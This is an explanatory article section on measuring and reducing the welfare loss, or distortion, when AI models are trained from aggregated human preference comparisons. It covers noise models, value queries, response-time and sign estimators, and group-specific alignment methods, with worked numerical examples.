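The guaranteed share is modest, at 25% for a uniform distribution, where ν is 0.5. A random pick meets the same guarantee without any votes, because its expected utility is the mean of the distribution, which is never below ν/2. If more than half of all utilities are 0, ν is 0 and so is the guaranteed share. If a developer knows the distribution's quartiles, a refined version raises the guaranteed share for a uniform distribution to 37.5%.

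Binomial voting may still do much better than its guarantee, but its points suit some populations better than others. With ten alternatives, a second place earns 99% as many points as a first place, which is a poor fit when people care mainly about getting their favourite.

### Small changes to the worst case

Smoothed analysis, which comes from the study of algorithms, also combines the two approaches. It measures how well a method performs after an imaginary adversary chooses the worst case and random noise changes it slightly. According to *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (2024), Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it in 2004 because the distributions behind average-case results may be unrealistic.

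*The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) allows people's underlying preferences to be correlated in any way but assumes that the noise in each person's vote is independent. It concludes that majority cycles may be of little concern in some natural settings, although they remain possible in the worst case. *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022) treats a desirable property of a voting rule as nearly as good as satisfied if, whatever the starting votes, it is very likely to hold after the noise is added. It finds that this helps with some properties but not others.

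In the 51–49 vote, adding a little noise to people's utilities removes exact ties but can still leave high distortion. In the worst case without noise, A's supporters are indifferent, so even tiny random changes to their utilities would lead about half of them to vote for B. B would then win easily, and the distortion would be 1. But if noise can change the gap between a person's two utilities by at most 0.05, the adversary can give A's supporters a gap just above 0.05. They all still vote for A, and the distortion is about 2.7.

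Alipour and Goyal describe their results for noisy rankings as a kind of smoothed analysis. An adversary chooses everyone's utilities, and noise then affects how people rank the alternatives. The Bradley–Terry formula follows when the noise has a Gumbel distribution. Smoothed analysis would normally measure welfare with the noisy utilities, whereas Alipour and Goyal use the original ones. In a large population the noise averages out, so the two measures nearly agree unless average utility is close to zero.

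### Assumptions about how people vote

The Bradley–Terry assumption restricts how people choose but not what their utilities are, so the bounds of Gölz and colleagues are still worst cases over populations. Even so, the assumption can make the worst case much smaller. Suppose A wins 51% of comparisons, β is 4.6, and each person's two utilities add up to 1. The worst-case distortion of choosing A is then about 1.44, half the 2.9 for exact votes. It occurs when 60% of people have utilities of 0.68 for A and 0.32 for B, and the other 40% have 0 and 1. At a β of 10, the worst case is about 1.9, and it approaches the figure for exact votes as mistakes disappear.

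Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang make a different assumption about behaviour in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (2023). People in their model consider everyone's welfare as well as their own, and rank each alternative by

(1 − γ) × own utility + γ × average utility.

The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures public spirit. When γ is 0, people vote purely for themselves.

Suppose that B has the higher average utility but a share q of people still vote for A. Each of them must gain enough personally from A to outweigh the loss to others. Their own utility for A must exceed their utility for B by at least γ/(1 − γ) times B's lead in average utility. Averaging over the whole population gives

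(average utility of B) / (average utility of A) ≤ 1 + (1 − γ)/(γq).

This limit does not require people's utilities to add up to 1. In the 51–49 vote with γ = ½, it is about 2.96. If each person's utilities also add up to 1, the worst case falls to 1.96.

With more alternatives, the Copeland winner beats or ties the best alternative either directly or through one other alternative. Applying the limit twice therefore shows that its distortion is at most (2/γ − 1)², however many alternatives there are. This bound is 9 when γ is ½ but 361 when γ is 0.1, so the guarantee is very weak when public spirit is low. For plurality and Borda, worst-case distortion grows in proportion to the number of alternatives. Flanigan and colleagues also show that Copeland's guarantee worsens by only a constant factor if up to half the people have no public spirit.

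People need to know something about other people's utilities to vote this way. Flanigan and colleagues suggest that deliberation, as in citizens' assemblies, could help. Their bounds also worsen only gradually when people misjudge the average utility. A rater working alone to compare two responses has much less information about other users. Instructions to consider all users might increase public spirit, but the rater would still have to guess how much the answer matters to those users.

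The table shows how the assumptions affect the loss from choosing A.

| Assumption | Distortion | Average utility lost |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case for exact votes | 2.92 | 0.49 |
| Worst case when γ is ½ | 1.96 | 0.32 |
| A's supporters average 0.6 for their favourite and B's average 0.9 | 1.82 | 0.29 |
| Worst case for a 51% win rate in Bradley–Terry comparisons (β = 4.6) | 1.44 | 0.18 |
| Expected loss with independent uniform utilities | 1.01 | 0.006 |
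| Both sides care equally on average | 1 | 0 |

All rows except the one for independent uniform utilities assume that each person's utilities add up to 1.

### Ratio or difference?

The last column of the table measures regret, which is a difference instead of a ratio. Unlike distortion, regret doesn't depend on where the utility scale has its zero. It still depends on the unit, so multiplying every utility by ten makes regret ten times as large.

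Distortion is a ratio, so it can mislead when little utility is at stake. Suppose the best response to one prompt has an average utility of 0.9 and the model's choice has 0.6, while for another prompt the two values are 0.02 and 0.01. The distortion is 1.5 for the first prompt and 2 for the second, but correcting the first mistake would raise average utility by 0.3 and correcting the second by only 0.01. A developer who wants to know where improvement would help most should compare the differences in utility instead of the ratios.

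Additive losses mislead when the scale makes every utility small. Under the unit-sum convention, someone who likes 50 of 100 responses equally and has no use for the rest assigns each good one a utility of only 0.02. Their additive loss from a useless response is therefore just 0.02, whereas a ratio would show that they lost all the benefit they could have had.

Average distortion also depends on whether the ratios or the utilities are averaged. Suppose that two populations are equally likely, the best response has an average utility of 1 in both, and a method obtains 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. The distortion is 1 in the first and 100 in the second, an average of 50.5. Dividing the expected best utility by the expected utility obtained gives only 1.98. Gonczarowski and colleagues divide the obtained utility by the best one, partly because the average of the inverse ratio can be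 infinite even for well-behaved distributions.

For the 51–49 vote, the two measures lead to almost the same lottery. Minimising the worst ratio gives A a probability of 50.7%, and minimising the worst difference gives it 51%, the same as picking a random person's favourite.

### Facts and attitudes to risk

Much of the disagreement about how to judge the error is factual. Evidence could show whether a minority cares more than the majority, how reliably raters choose, how much they consider other people, and whether mistakes on different prompts have a common cause.

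These facts can matter even when a developer is fairly confident. Suppose that both sides of the 51–49 vote probably care equally, with an average utility of 0.75 for their favourite, but B's supporters might care more, with averages of 0.6 for A's supporters and 0.9 for B's, as above. Choosing A gains 0.01 in average utility if the sides care equally and loses 0.29 if B's supporters care more. B therefore has the higher expected utility if the chance that its supporters care more is above about 3%. If A's supporters are just as likely to be the ones who care more, the two possibilities roughly cancel and A is better again. Whether to follow the majority here therefore depends on whether there is reason to think that B's supporters have more at stake.

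People could still have other disagreements even if they accepted the same probabilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the two sides care equally, a 5% chance that B's supporters care more, and a 5% chance that A's supporters care more. A developer could have the model always give response A, or have it choose at random for each answer, with a 50.7% chance of giving A.

| | Always A | A 50.7% of the time |
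|---|---|---|
| Average utility if both sides care equally | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| If B's supporters care more | 0.355 | 0.498 |
| If A's supporters care more | 0.655 | 0.502 |
| Expected average utility | 0.505 | 0.500 |

The mixture lowers expected utility by 0.005 and raises the lowest result from 0.355 to 0.498. More data about these people would change the probabilities, but it would not determine how much expected utility is worth giving up for protection against a bad result. A developer who makes thousands of unrelated choices can reasonably decline the protection, because the gains and losses will largely cancel out. But 0.005 seems little to give up when one choice affects every answer a model gives.

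## Can the error be reduced by asking people more or by answering groups differently?

Most of the bounds so far assume that people only rank or compare alternatives, and that everyone gets the same behaviour. Changing either assumption can reduce the loss. If response times follow a standard model from psychology, one timed comparison per person is in principle enough to remove distortion. In an experiment with coffee ratings, giving different groups different answers lowered the average distortion for the worst-served group from 1.28 to 1.08. But these methods need extra assumptions, and with group-specific answers people no longer share one system.

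### Asking people for numbers

The most direct way to learn how much people care is to ask them. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) studies value queries, in which a person who has already ranked the alternatives states their utility for one of them.

Asking each person even one question about their utilities can limit the distortion. If utilities have no common normalisation, a deterministic rule that uses only rankings can have arbitrarily high distortion. Suppose instead that each person states the utility of their favourite, and the developer picks the alternative with the highest total stated utility. With m alternatives, the winner gets at least 1/m of the sum of all the stated utilities, and no alternative can be worth more than that sum. The distortion is therefore at most m, or 4 for four responses. Asking about each person's top λ alternatives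 lowers the limit to 1 + (m − 1)/λ, which is 2.5 for four responses and two questions per person.

A binary search saves questions when there are many alternatives. Suppose someone ranks 100 responses and values their favourite at 0.8. To find the lowest-ranked response worth at least half that, the developer first asks how much the person values one in the middle of the ranking. If it is worth less than 0.4, the developer next searches the higher-ranked responses, and otherwise the lower-ranked ones. Seven questions are enough to find the cutoff.

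The developer can repeat the search for a quarter of the favourite's utility, then an eighth and so on, which divides each person's ranking into bands. The developer gives every response in a band the utility of the lowest one, which understates its utility by at most half. After eight searches, the remaining responses have so little utility that the developer can count them as 0. This takes at most 57 questions per person and keeps the distortion below 4.

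Amanatidis and colleagues prove the following guarantees for deterministic methods of this kind:

| Questions per person | Worst-case distortion is at most of order |
|---|---|
| 1 | m |
| Order log m | √m |
| Order k log m | m^(1/(k + 1)) |
| Order log² m | 1 (a constant) |

Caragiannis and Fehrs prove that any deterministic method with constant worst-case distortion needs at least order log m questions per person. The minimum is therefore between order log m and order log² m. They also give a randomised method that uses order log m questions and has distortion of order log m.

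These savings are modest for realistic numbers of responses. With 100 responses, the method needs 57 questions, more than half the 100 it would take to ask for every utility and remove the distortion completely. With 10,000 responses it needs only 211, but nobody could first rank that many responses.

The answers don't have to be exact. If each is within a factor of two of the truth, the one-question guarantee gets at most four times weaker. A bigger problem is that the numbers must mean the same thing for everyone, since each person's utilities no longer have to add up to 1. Anyone can also gain influence by exaggerating.

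### When one question is enough

A developer who cares about average distortion can ask people much less. Caragiannis and Fehrs designed a method called MEAN for people whose utilities are all 0 or 1. It assumes that each utility is independently 1 with a known probability p, so a person likes about pm of the m alternatives. MEAN asks each person about only one alternative, the one they rank in position pm, rounded down, or their favourite if pm is below 1.

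With ten responses and a p of 0.3, each person is asked whether they like their third choice. If they do, they must also like their first and second, so one answer can reveal three utilities. MEAN then picks the response with the most likes confirmed this way.

MEAN's average distortion is at most 27 for any number of people and alternatives and any value of p, and it can be much lower. In the earlier example where strong preferences were very rare, the best voting rule had an average distortion of 5.9. MEAN's is very close to 1 in that example, because it asks everyone whether they value their favourite, and the answers almost always identify the best alternative.

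For other distributions, the developer can choose a cutoff at random from a suitable list and treat utilities above it as 1 and the rest as 0. The average distortion is then at most of order log m for several common distributions, including the exponential. Asking one question limits distortion much less in the worst case. Every deterministic one-question method has a worst-case distortion of at least order √m, even when all utilities are 0 or 1.

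### Two comparisons from the same person

People may find it easier to make another comparison than to state a number. A second comparison helps because it shows which preferences occur together in the same person. Consider two populations:

- In the first, half the people rank A > B > C and half rank C > B > A.
- In the second, half the people rank B > A > C and half rank C > A > B.

Every pair of responses splits both populations evenly, so one comparison per person can't tell the populations apart. But if everyone has a utility of 1 for their first choice, 0.6 for their second and 0 for their third, the best response is B for the first population and A for the second. In each population, the best response has an average utility of 0.6, while the others have 0.5.

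Asking each person to compare both A with B and B with C distinguishes the two populations. People who choose A over B also choose B over C in the first population, but choose C over B in the second. Asking each person for the best of the three also distinguishes the populations, because nobody in the first picks B and nobody in the second picks A.

Halpern and colleagues report more general results of this kind. If people's utilities take certain forms, two comparisons per person or best-of-three choices are enough to identify the complete mix of preference types. But choices carry information about how strongly people feel only when they are noisy. If people never make mistakes, extra comparisons of the same responses only reveal more of each person's ranking, and the classical losses remain.

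A developer needs to know which answers came from the same person, though not who that person is. Some existing datasets link each person's answers. For example, Community Alignment, the dataset of best-of-four choices, contains about 65 comparisons per person on average.

### Using the time people take to choose

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, by Federico Echenique and colleagues, uses this to estimate average utility from one comparison per person.

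The method relies on the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe how people choose between two options. A person accumulates evidence about X and Y. The running total starts at zero and moves randomly, with an average drift rate equal to the person's utility for X minus their utility for Y. The person chooses X if the total reaches a threshold b and Y if it reaches −b. If we ignore how long each choice takes, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 2b.

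Suppose b is 5, so β is 10, and the population contains equal numbers of people like Ana, Ben and Chloe. X wins 59% of comparisons even though Y has the higher average utility. But people like Ana and Ben, who only slightly prefer X, take about 19 units of time on average, while people like Chloe, who strongly prefer Y, take about 5.

The estimator gives each choice a positive number if the person chose X and a negative one if they chose Y. Faster choices get numbers further from zero. With a b of 5, a choice after 5 units of time counts for 0.80 and a choice after 19 units for 0.08. The formula makes each person's expected number equal their utility difference, whatever that difference is. The mean over the population is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average utility difference. In this example it approaches −0.2, so the developer correctly picks Y.

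With unlimited data, the distortion falls to 1. This doesn't contradict the earlier lower limit for one comparison per person, which applies when the developer sees only the choices.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulated and real choices. In the simulations, the error of the standard Bradley–Terry fit stopped falling as the sample grew, while the error of their estimator kept falling. The real data contained 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The researchers fitted each person separately to calculate a target for the average preference, then compared each method's estimate with it. With 5,000 choices, the estimate that used response times was about 4° from the target, compared with about 6.5° for the standard fit. Both estimates were close, and choosing when to receive a reward is much simpler than comparing two long answers.

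The method also assumes that everyone has the same threshold. The developer can estimate it from the fastest responses, because very fast responses are rarer when the threshold is high. If thresholds differ, this estimate approaches the lowest threshold in the population. Suppose Chloe has a threshold of 5 but some other people have 2.5. A choice she makes after 5 units of time would then count for about 0.13 instead of 0.80, because the method would treat her caution as near-indifference. If thresholds vary by type of task or pool of raters, estimating a separate one for each would help.

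Reading time causes a similar problem. The method can correct for a delay that is the same for everyone, but people read at different speeds, and someone comparing two long answers may spend most of the time reading. Standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response times, so nobody knows how well the method would work on them.

### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, propose a method that needs only one ordinary comparison per person. They first explain why the standard reward fit misjudges the average when a reward is a weighted sum of features. If feature differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the fit weights each person in proportion to how variable their choices are, so people with strong preferences have the least influence. Someone who chooses each response half the time gets about 25 times as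 much weight as someone who chooses the same one 99% of the time.

The standard method fits rewards to the share of people who choose each response. The sign estimator instead fits rewards so that the chosen response scores higher in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of the margin.

This gives the right order if people's utilities are symmetric around the average, meaning that for every person who likes a response more than average by some amount, another person likes it less by the same amount. A response then wins more than half of its comparisons with another exactly when it has the higher average utility.

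The assumption rules out a minority that cares much more than everyone else. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, X's utility minus Y's is −0.2 on average. Ana and Ben are each 0.4 above this average and Chloe is 0.8 below it, so the differences are not symmetric around it. When β is 10, X wins 59% of comparisons, and the sign estimator wrongly picks it, as RLHF does.

The same is true of an example Aouad and colleagues use to criticise RLHF, in which 70% of people mildly prefer an option and 30% strongly oppose it. The option wins at least 51% of comparisons however strong the opposition is, so the sign estimator would choose it too.

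The sign estimator did better than RLHF in a test with 200 simulated people. Each was based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions, and GPT-4o-mini predicted their preferences for 43,834 pairs of responses. Compared with the standard fit, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63° to 41°, and disagreement with the true average about which response was better from about 12% to 8%. The simulated people did not meet the symmetry assumption, so the method can help even when that assumption fails. An error of 41° is still large, however, and in theory halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

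### What an average can hide

All of these methods aim for a high average utility, which may not be the right goal. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, so a developer who looks only at the average has no reason to prefer one over the other.

Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, is higher for the first response (2 × 2 = 4) than for the second (3 × 1 = 3). Multiplying one person's utilities by 10 multiplies every product by 10 and leaves the ranking unchanged, so people's utilities don't need a common unit. Nash welfare also gives great weight to anyone who would otherwise get almost nothing. X leaves Chloe with 0, so its product is 0, while Y's is 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.16.

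However, Nash welfare can give one person too much power. Suppose one response gives 99 people a utility of 1 and the remaining person 0, while another gives all 100 people 0.01. The second response has higher Nash welfare, even though it gives 99 people 0.99 less each and the other person only 0.01 more.

A developer who wants to protect minorities also needs better data, because one comparison per person can't distinguish general indifference from an even split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person can, but they don't show what should count as a utility of zero, so the developer would still have to choose a zero for everyone. Adding 1 to both of Chloe's utilities would leave all her choices unchanged, but it would raise X's product from 0 to 0.36 and Y's from 0.16 to 0.32, making X the better response.

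### Giving groups different answers

The developer can avoid some of these conflicts by giving people different answers. Suppose half the users have a utility of 1 for response A and 0 for B, and the other half have the reverse. Any single lottery over A and B gives an average utility of ½. If the model has each user's type as input, it can give everyone their favourite, for an average of 1. Its distortion relative to the best single lottery is then ½, which is below 1 because the benchmark uses the same lottery for everyone.

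*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, by Jacob Brodkey, Roberto Tamez and Aaron Roth, extends this idea to groups whose members don't all agree. If no one belongs to more than one group, a developer can run NLHF separately on each. But a user might be a parent, a nurse and over 60, and 20 overlapping groups can produce more than a million combinations. Brodkey and colleagues therefore train one policy for all the groups. Their method, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), works as follows:

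1. Each group has its own lottery over responses and a weight. A user gets a weighted mixture of the lotteries for all the groups they belong to.
2. The developer asks one user to compare two responses.
3. For each of that user's groups, the training algorithm shifts the lottery towards the response the user chose. It also raises the group's weight if its lottery did better than the mixture in that comparison, and lowers the weight if it did worse.
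4. After many users, the final policy averages the mixtures from every round.

With enough comparisons, no fixed lottery that the KL constraint allows can win more than half of its comparisons against this policy within any listed group. The linearisation lemma then applies to each group separately, so every group's distortion is at most K, which is about 2.35 when β is 4.6. K is also the best possible guarantee for a whole population. Each group's distortion is measured against the best single lottery for that group.

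The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but a guarantee for a small group takes a lot of data. Suppose there are ten groups, β is 4.6, the reference policy gives each of four responses equally often, and there is no limit on how far training may move the model. One group contains 1% of users, and its best response has an average utility of 0.5. For the theorem to guarantee a distortion below 3 for that group with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 21 million comparisons for a single prompt if the algorithm chooses which responses to compare, and about 41 million if the pairs are random.

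The guarantee improves when a group's members want similar things. Let R be the average utility they would get from their individual favourites minus what they would get from the group's best allowed lottery. With unlimited data, GLHF loses at most (K − 1)R in average utility. If individual favourites average 0.80 and the best single response averages 0.76, R is 0.04. If β is 4.6, the loss is at most 0.054 and the distortion is at most 1.08. If everyone in the group has the same favourite and the model may always give it, R is 0 and the distortion falls to 1.

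### The coffee experiment

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They defined six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They gave the learning methods one comparison per person, generated from the ratings, and measured the results using other people's ratings as utilities. The comparisons contained no mistakes, so K was infinite and the theory gave no useful guarantee.

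In each run, the researchers recorded the highest distortion in any group. The table gives the average of these values over all runs. It also gives results from a second experiment, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?"

| Method | Coffee ratings | Ratings of AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
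| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Uniform random choice, without training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, choosing at random served the worst-off group better than either method that trained one lottery for everyone. Those methods raised the average for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. Choosing at random did much worse with the AI answers, partly because two of the six were factually wrong.

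The gains may be smaller in practice, because the researchers used about 10% of the ratings to help choose the groups and deliberately included some groups whose preferences differed from the average. A developer whose groups don't predict people's preferences would gain nothing. Brodkey and colleagues prove that K is then still the best possible bound in the worst case.

### The cost of treating groups differently

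To give group-specific answers, the developer must know each user's groups, which may require sensitive information. The guarantee also covers only a group's average, so some people will get answers that suit their group but not them, as could happen to a beginner with an expert's taste in coffee.

Average utility can also reward false answers that people like. A model that gave each political group its preferred account of an election could score very well. People can more easily compare and challenge what they were told when everyone gets the same answer.

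The model also assumes that people care only about the answers they get themselves. That is reasonable for coffee, but people may care a great deal about whether an AI system helps someone else write a threatening message. If the two types of user in the A and B example cared only about how often the system gave each response overall, group-specific answers would average ½, no better than a single lottery.

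### How one person's influence affects others

Some decisions, such as who should receive a donated kidney, can't be made differently for each group. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses how each person's preferences affect other people's welfare in such cases.

They describe each response by a set of features and assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. A model's impact is how much more of each feature people get than if it chose between two responses at random. Suppose the impact is +0.3 for caution and −0.1 for length. Someone who gives caution a weight of 2 and length a weight of 1 gains 0.5, while someone with weights of −1 and 1 loses 0.4. Each person's gain is a weighted sum of the impacts, so finding the best model is a linear optimisation problem.

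Wojtowicz and colleagues use this to show how RLHF distributes influence. They assume that the model gets the same mix of questions in training and in use, and chooses between two responses with the probabilities its fitted rewards imply. Each person's expected welfare is then the same as if the model answered each question by picking a labeller at random and following that person's choice.

If Ana, Ben and Chloe each label once without mistakes, the model gives X two-thirds of the time and Y one-third of the time. The average utility is 0.47, compared with 0.6 if the model always gave Y, so the distortion is 1.29. Chloe has only a third of the influence, although she has the most at stake.

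If people label without mistakes, ignoring how much they care means nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whereas with value queries people can gain by exaggerating. But following a random labeller can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the possible gain when a small group has a strong preference and the majority has a weak opposing one. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find losses this severe in four real datasets covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI responses.

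They also propose welfare floors, which maximise the average gain while ensuring that nobody's gain falls below a chosen level. This amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. A floor can greatly reduce the average gain. If the model always gives Y instead of flipping a coin between X and Y, Ana and Ben each lose 0.1 and Chloe gains 0.5. If nobody may do worse than under the coin flip, the model can only flip the coin, and Chloe gains nothing. If each person may lose up to 0.05, the model can give Y 75% of the time, and Chloe gains 0.25.

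A floor on each person's average gain over many prompts is less restrictive, because Ana's gains on some prompts can offset her losses on others. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested such floors on choices by 2,387 people in Community Alignment. Without a floor, some people did worse than under random choice, even when the model maximised average utility. Floors limited these losses but lowered average utility, and stricter floors lowered it more. Most of this reduction came from protecting a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.
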